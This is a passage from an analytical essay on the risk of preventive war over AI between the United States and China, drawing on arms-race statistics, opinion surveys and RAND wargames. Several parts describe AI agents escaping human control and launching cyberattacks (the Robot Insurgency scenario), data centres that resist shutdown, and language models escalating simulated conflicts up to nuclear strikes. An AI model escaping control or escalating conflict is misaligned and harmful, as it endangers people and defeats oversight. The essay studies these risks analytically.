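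A country can give assurances it doesn't mean, so they look for more credible signals, such as public promises that would damage the country's reputation if it broke them. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which trampling would be very difficult or impossible. Their more practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers. Delaney similarly hopes for an AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others, and for better lie detectors that could show whether leaders meant what they signed.

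Patell and Guest acknowledge that a cost that looks large today may be trivial to a country that superintelligence has made vastly richer. An aggressive government could therefore act restrained, wait until it was dominant and then break its word. They add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they might have no chance to do so after trampling. American intentions can also change with an election, as Iran's leaders found when Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement.

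Another weakness of the rules for AI models is that China would have to check that the model it had inspected was the one the Pentagon used, and that nobody had retrained it afterwards. An American government that wanted to reassure China would also have to stop describing AI as a race for global dominance, which is how the White House described it in July 2025. Because this would be much easier than most of the other measures, it would also prove much less.

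Yet restraint may not have to be fully convincing. As Patell and Guest admit, a rival that was certain of American dominance and American malice would probably not believe any of these signals. But a real government would be unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States would be the one to gain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose China thinks each of these is 60% likely, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If American signals cut the last figure to 30%, the total drops to about 11%, which could be enough to make waiting better than war. The reassurance would have to last only until China caught up or the danger passed.

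### Surviving an attack

Mueller's essay describes three types of strategy for averting an attack on an AI project: protecting the project, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better than war. Threats are least useful against sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. The restraint strategy is of the third type. Mueller and David Frelinger have since developed a strategy based mainly on protection.

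Frelinger and Mueller describe a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new military uses of AI by its adversaries. It would aim to avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI took, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down. The RAND study on preventive attack recommends something similar. If AGI requires enormous amounts of computing, developers could spread the work over several hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker could not stop the work by destroying a few of them. This would change two of the study's four variables by making an attack more expensive and less effective, and it would not require the rival to trust anyone.

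The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. Submarines made nuclear deterrence more stable because they let a country retaliate after an attack, which preserved the existing balance of power, whereas a protected AI project continues to change it. If China feared what the project would produce, hardening it would leave China still afraid but unable to stop it. Defences against Chinese military AI might increase that fear, as Reagan's missile shield did in Moscow.

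Hardened sites also take years to build, and until they are ready the rival can see its chance to attack disappearing. Tirpitz expected his fleet to pass through a similar danger zone. Spreading work among existing data centres would be quicker and less conspicuous, though training a model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place.

Restraint and resilience could work together, since restraint gives a rival less reason to attack and resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed. If the American government pursued only resilience, it would be asking China to accept a stronger project on trust. Resilience also does little to address the fear that AI will escape human control. A data centre that can survive an attack may be harder for anyone to shut down, including a foreign government with good evidence that the owners have lost control of their AI.

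## What arms-race data, surveys and exercises show

Burdette and Demelash conclude from theory that the danger depends on what leaders believe. No war over AI has happened, so nobody can test this conclusion directly, but researchers can test parts of it separately. Political scientists have counted how often past arms races ended in war, pollsters have asked the public about competing with China, and RAND has asked experienced people to advise an imaginary president. None of this work covers the whole path from fear to attack.

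### Arms races and war

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace checked whether both sides had been arming quickly before each of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Most of the disputes that followed an arms race led to war, and hardly any of the others did.

Erich Weede objected that Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of opponents and counted each pair separately, so two wars supplied many of his cases. Wallace had also measured racing by multiplying the growth in one side's military spending by the growth in the other's, so a huge increase by one country could count as a race. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated Wallace's analysis, but combined the pairs and counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years.

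| Study | Disputes after a race or mutual build-up | Of these, led to war | Other disputes | Of these, led to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Diehl's figures still show proportionally more wars after build-ups, but only 12 of his disputes followed one. If build-ups made no difference, three or more of his 13 wars would fall among those 12 disputes by chance about a quarter of the time. Susan Sample later compared the rival measures, starting with another article called *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997). She found a link between build-ups and war before 1945 that largely disappeared in the nuclear age, which matters for the United States and China because both have nuclear weapons.

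All these studies began with disputes. If arming sometimes frightens a rival into avoiding a dispute, the studies miss those cases and make racing look more dangerous than it is. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to correct this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005). They started from a list of strategic rivalries since 1816, pairs of states whose officials saw each other as threatening competitors, and looked for periods when both sides were rapidly increasing their spending or their troops. Disputes and wars were more common after races, so deterrence did not seem to be the usual result.

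Racing can look dangerous simply because rivals are more likely both to race and to go to war. In a hypothetical example, half of 100 pairs of rivals race, and 20% go to war whether they race or not. Among 1,000 pairs that are not rivals, 10% race and 1% go to war, again regardless of racing. The 150 racing pairs then fight 11 wars (a rate of 7.3%) and the 950 other pairs fight 19 (2%), even though racing has no effect.

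Gibler and his colleagues avoided the crudest form of this mistake by comparing rivals with other rivals. But a rivalry can become more hostile from one year to the next, and governments arm when they think war is coming. Britain rearmed faster in 1939 than in 1935 because Hitler had become more threatening, and a statistician who saw only the budgets and the outbreak of war might conclude that the budgets caused the war. Comparing only rivals can also understate the harm done by arms races, because an earlier race may have helped create the rivalry. Bönker, for example, thinks the naval race deepened Anglo-German distrust.

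Charles Glaser adds in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that arming may have been the safer choice even when the race ended in war, because a country facing a truly aggressive neighbour might have been attacked sooner if it had not armed. He criticises arming only when it exceeded what a government's circumstances justified. These cases matter most for judging the effects of fear, but the usual data on budgets and troops cannot identify them. Such data would show Britain in 1909 and the United States during the missile gap only as countries that were arming.

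These statistics therefore concern the last step in the causal chain, from arming to violence, and do not measure whether anyone was afraid. Fuhrmann and Kreps's study of nuclear programmes, the closest statistical work on attacks themselves, includes no targets that had nuclear weapons.

### Applying the findings to AI

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) apply this research to AI, though they focus mainly on smaller wars. They argue that a war such as the one in Ukraine could make a war between great powers more likely by serving as a testing ground. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, uses machine vision to pick out about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Other armed forces have watched such systems work and moved money into autonomous weapons and defences against drones.

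Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They consider it an open question whether this makes a great-power war more likely. It could if leaders came to believe that AI favoured the attacker, or if machines left them less time to decide in a crisis. The United States and China are already rivals, and a 2011 study by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, which Kempkey and colleagues also cite, found that arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war.

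However, cheap drones have inflicted heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, so the new weapons may favour the defender. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, denies that AI competition meets the usual definition of an arms race, because spending on military AI falls far short of the abnormal growth that marks one. The older studies would have trouble detecting an AI race in any case, because they count whole defence budgets. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, just under Diehl's threshold, so by that test there was no arms race in those years, whatever the two countries were doing with AI.

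To see how testing grounds might matter, Kempkey and colleagues multiply three quantities:

risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars.

An instability effect of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference. If, for illustration, a crisis occurred once every ten years and had a 5% chance of becoming a war, the yearly risk would be 0.5%, and an instability effect of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6%. The study estimates only the direction of the change, not whether the true figure is nearer to 1.01 or 3. For the testing-ground pathway, it rates an increase as "somewhat likely" as AI advances. Its terms come from the British government's yardstick for intelligence assessments, which defines "likely" as 55% to 75% but has no "somewhat likely" category. The judgement is best read as an informed opinion that the risk will rise, perhaps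 slightly.

The Cold War is the main evidence against alarm, since none of its dozens of proxy wars escalated into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was real and that crisis management prevented escalation. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. The absence of a superpower war is also consistent with some risk of escalation. If each of 50 proxy wars had a 6% chance of escalating, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did.

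### What the public thinks about racing China

Surveys give only indirect evidence on whether fear changes policy, because the public does not set export controls or choose targets. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an experiment on how warnings about an AI arms race affect opinion, which was part of a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. All respondents read that analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third also warned of such a war but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

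Respondents then rated their agreement with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

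Only the Musk article, which warned of a catastrophic war, had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably raise agreement. The Hawking article gave much the same warning as Musk's but changed little. With three articles and two policies, the experiment tested six effects, so even if none of the articles worked, there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one effect would pass the usual test of significance. The experiment is weak evidence that warnings of war need not increase support for arming, and it was done well before ChatGPT was released.

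The same survey found that Americans did not think they were ahead. Respondents compared one country's AI research with that of other industrialised countries. 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, while 52% said this of Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 estimate that put China's AI capability at about half of America's. If that estimate was roughly right, part of the public already overestimated China's capability before politicians gave it much attention.

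By 2025 the White House was calling AI a race for global dominance. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people conducted that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 10, and 72% rated it at least 6. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost the same, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing at least 6.

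People who rated themselves more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important, after allowing for age, sex and education, but they were not clearly more worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from views of China in general and not from fears about AI. If so, telling people more about AI would do little to increase or reduce it. The inference is reasonable, although people who call themselves familiar with AI may simply be enthusiasts. The questions also mentioned no trade-offs, so someone who gave American leadership 10 out of 10 might still refuse to pay higher taxes for it, let alone risk a war.

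Americans favored caution, however, when a poll asked them to choose between caution and speed. In the June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

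The AI Policy Institute, which conducted the poll, campaigns for caution, and the poll's wording favored the careful approach. It described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent who feared China and did not care about losing control of AI could easily have chosen it. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Many of the people who rejected a race evidently still wanted to keep the technology from China.

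The poll and the RAND survey are therefore compatible. Many Americans want their country to lead, want to deny China the technology and want AI companies to be careful, so a politician could find support for almost any combination of those aims.

### From worry about AI to support for force

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents judged six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal matters to machines that kill without a human decision. One of the predictions the researchers registered in advance was that people who saw AI as risky would be less willing to let armed forces use it.

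People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, not less. Seeing benefits in AI was the strongest predictor of support, and favouring the use of force in general also predicted it. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people regard military AI as a strategic necessity, reasoning that if the technology is dangerous, their own side should have it. If so, these citizens are reasoning as states do in a security dilemma. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, which is consistent with this explanation.

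The result has other possible explanations. People who follow the news closely may know more about both the dangers of AI and its use in war. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which would raise their scores on both questions. A general sense that AI is risky does not show whether someone fears a foreign army or a runaway machine. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. The result gives reason to doubt that fear of AI automatically makes people want less of it, but it is weaker evidence that fear makes them want more.

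In all nine countries, approval was lowest for machines that kill without a human decision. In an early 2026 survey of 1,976 American adults, published by the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. People can hold this view and still support a war that humans decide to start.

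None of these surveys asked whether the United States should attack a foreign AI project. There is experimental research on AI and support for force, but it studies AI as the weapon rather than the target. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative American sample. The experiments varied how much independence a weapon had from its human operator and measured support for using force, trust in the weapon and how much people blamed drone operators for civilian deaths.

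No large experiment on public support for striking a rival's AI programme seems to have been published by late 2026. Two informal pilots each asked about 40 volunteers to imagine being president and decide whether to order such a strike, but these samples are too small to represent the public.

The nearest substitute is a survey experiment about nuclear weapons. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 1,273 Americans about bombing the nuclear sites of an unnamed country that would soon have its first bomb. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. About 53% supported an attack when the country was not a democracy, compared with 42% when it was. Support was lower in a similar British experiment, at about 34% and 21% respectively. Respondents saw the non-democracy as more threatening, and Tomz and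 Weeks attributed part of the difference in support to that perception.

Because they assigned the descriptions at random, they can say that describing the country as a democracy caused the drop in support. Their result suggests that many people will accept a preventive attack, and that fear of the target matters. But the country they described did not yet have nuclear weapons, could not destroy American cities in reply, and was building something that everyone recognises as a weapon. To apply the result to AI, researchers would have to run a version in which the target was a data centre and the other side had China's arsenal. They could also tell some respondents that the project might give its owner dominance and others that it might escape its owner's control, to test the two fears separately.

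### Exercises with advisers

Public support may make an attack easier, but a small group would decide on it, probably in secret and at short notice. RAND has tried to learn how such a group might think, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard exercise, "Day After AGI". Ten to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without preparing. In a typical run they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They get intelligence reports about a crisis, question an expert, discuss options that their imaginary staff has prepared and recommend what the president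 should do. The scenario then moves forward, and they advise again. Notetakers record the discussion, and researchers look for themes that recur when different people play the same scenario.

The Two Moonshots scenario is the most relevant to preventive attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, summarises six runs of it, which would have involved between 60 and 96 people if each was the usual size. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme meant to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later they heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted the government's help.

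Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, one that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American AI in ways that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash's theory would predict this pattern. "More aggressive" covers efforts to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI, so the response could be as mild as an export rule and need not be an attack.

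The exercise also separated the two fears unusually well. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate their own country's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had the same intelligence reports, so their disagreement came largely from what each person believed about AI.

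That does not prove that the beliefs produced the advice, because Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random. Someone who already wanted to be tough on China might have found the idea of a lasting advantage attractive for that reason. A firmer test would tell half the groups that the first country's lead would last for decades and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year. If the first half then gave more aggressive advice, the belief would be the likely cause.

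The scenario also stipulated that China had launched a crash programme, although the record up to late 2026 contains little sign of one. Participants still realised that they had to judge whether the 12-month timetable was believable and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Ministers in 1909 had lacked that ability, because they could count Krupp's guns but knew little about the delays in German shipyards.

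In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later, investigators blame AI agents that have escaped human control. Smith and colleagues found in four runs of the exercise that participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. During that first week, a government that fears China could retaliate against it for an attack no Chinese official ordered.

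RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China spreads propaganda that exploits American anger over lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out who was behind events in time to respond, because protests, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. RAND's researchers wrote the attacks into the scenario, which shows that they thought the possibility serious enough to rehearse but is not evidence that China would carry out such attacks.

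### Breakwater and the limits of a game

The exercises described so far let participants advise only one government, against a rival whose moves the designers had scripted. To study how two countries' fears affect each other, a game has to let both sides act. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces such a game, called Breakwater. It is meant to show under what conditions competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow down each other's AI industries, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

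Those questions bear more directly on preventive attack than anything in the surveys. RAND rightly presents what it has drawn from the early plays as "initial observations and hypotheses". An attack in one play would show that informed people could persuade themselves to attack. Learning which beliefs make attacks more common would require many plays, with some features changed and others held constant. An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, covers a longer period and a wider subject. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes it as a study of how national leaders might cope with bringing AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural strains.

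Games are good at revealing what people have failed to think about. Participants who have to recommend something within two hours soon discover that nobody knows how to check a company's claim to have built AGI, or whom to call about a runaway AI agent. Smith and colleagues use the exercises mainly to identify the information, capabilities and plans that a government would want before a crisis.

Such findings can be right and still not affect policy. In September 1964 a Pentagon war game called Sigma II suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give in. Senior officials took part, but the following March the United States began a bombing campaign that lasted more than three years.

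Games are much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is. Designers choose the crisis, and they tend to choose an eventful one because few people would play a scenario in which China spends its money on factory robots and no conflict follows. People who accept an invitation to discuss AGI probably take it more seriously than the average cabinet member. Players in the same room also influence one another, so six runs with 80 people are closer to six observations than to 80. Nobody will die if the players' advice is bad, which could make them reckless, or they could be cautious because colleagues are watching and they have nothing to lose by waiting.

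There is some evidence on which of these is more common. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examines declassified records of American political and military war games from 1958 to 1972. The players, drawn from the country's policy elite, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Presidents in those years were reluctant too, so the games matched real behaviour on this point. But by then people knew roughly what nuclear weapons would do. Sabotaging a data centre looks far less drastic, and players have no comparable experience from which to judge where it might lead.

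The exercises are also limited because nearly all the players in published games have been American or have taken American roles. Whether China would attack an American project is at least as important, since China is behind. An American who plays a Chinese leader shows what Americans think Chinese leaders fear, and officials misjudged what foreign leaders feared in both 1904 and 1983.

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which are cheap to run and can play thousands of times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by having them run simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts to some extent, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear strike. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national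 security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly when the researchers altered the scenario.

An army that planned to take advice from such models would want to know this, though newer models may behave differently. But the results don't help predict whether a frightened president would order a strike. A model has no country to lose and no memory of a war, and it produces its answers from patterns in text, including much fiction and commentary about crises. Running it ten thousand times gives a precise estimate only of what that model will write in response to that scenario.
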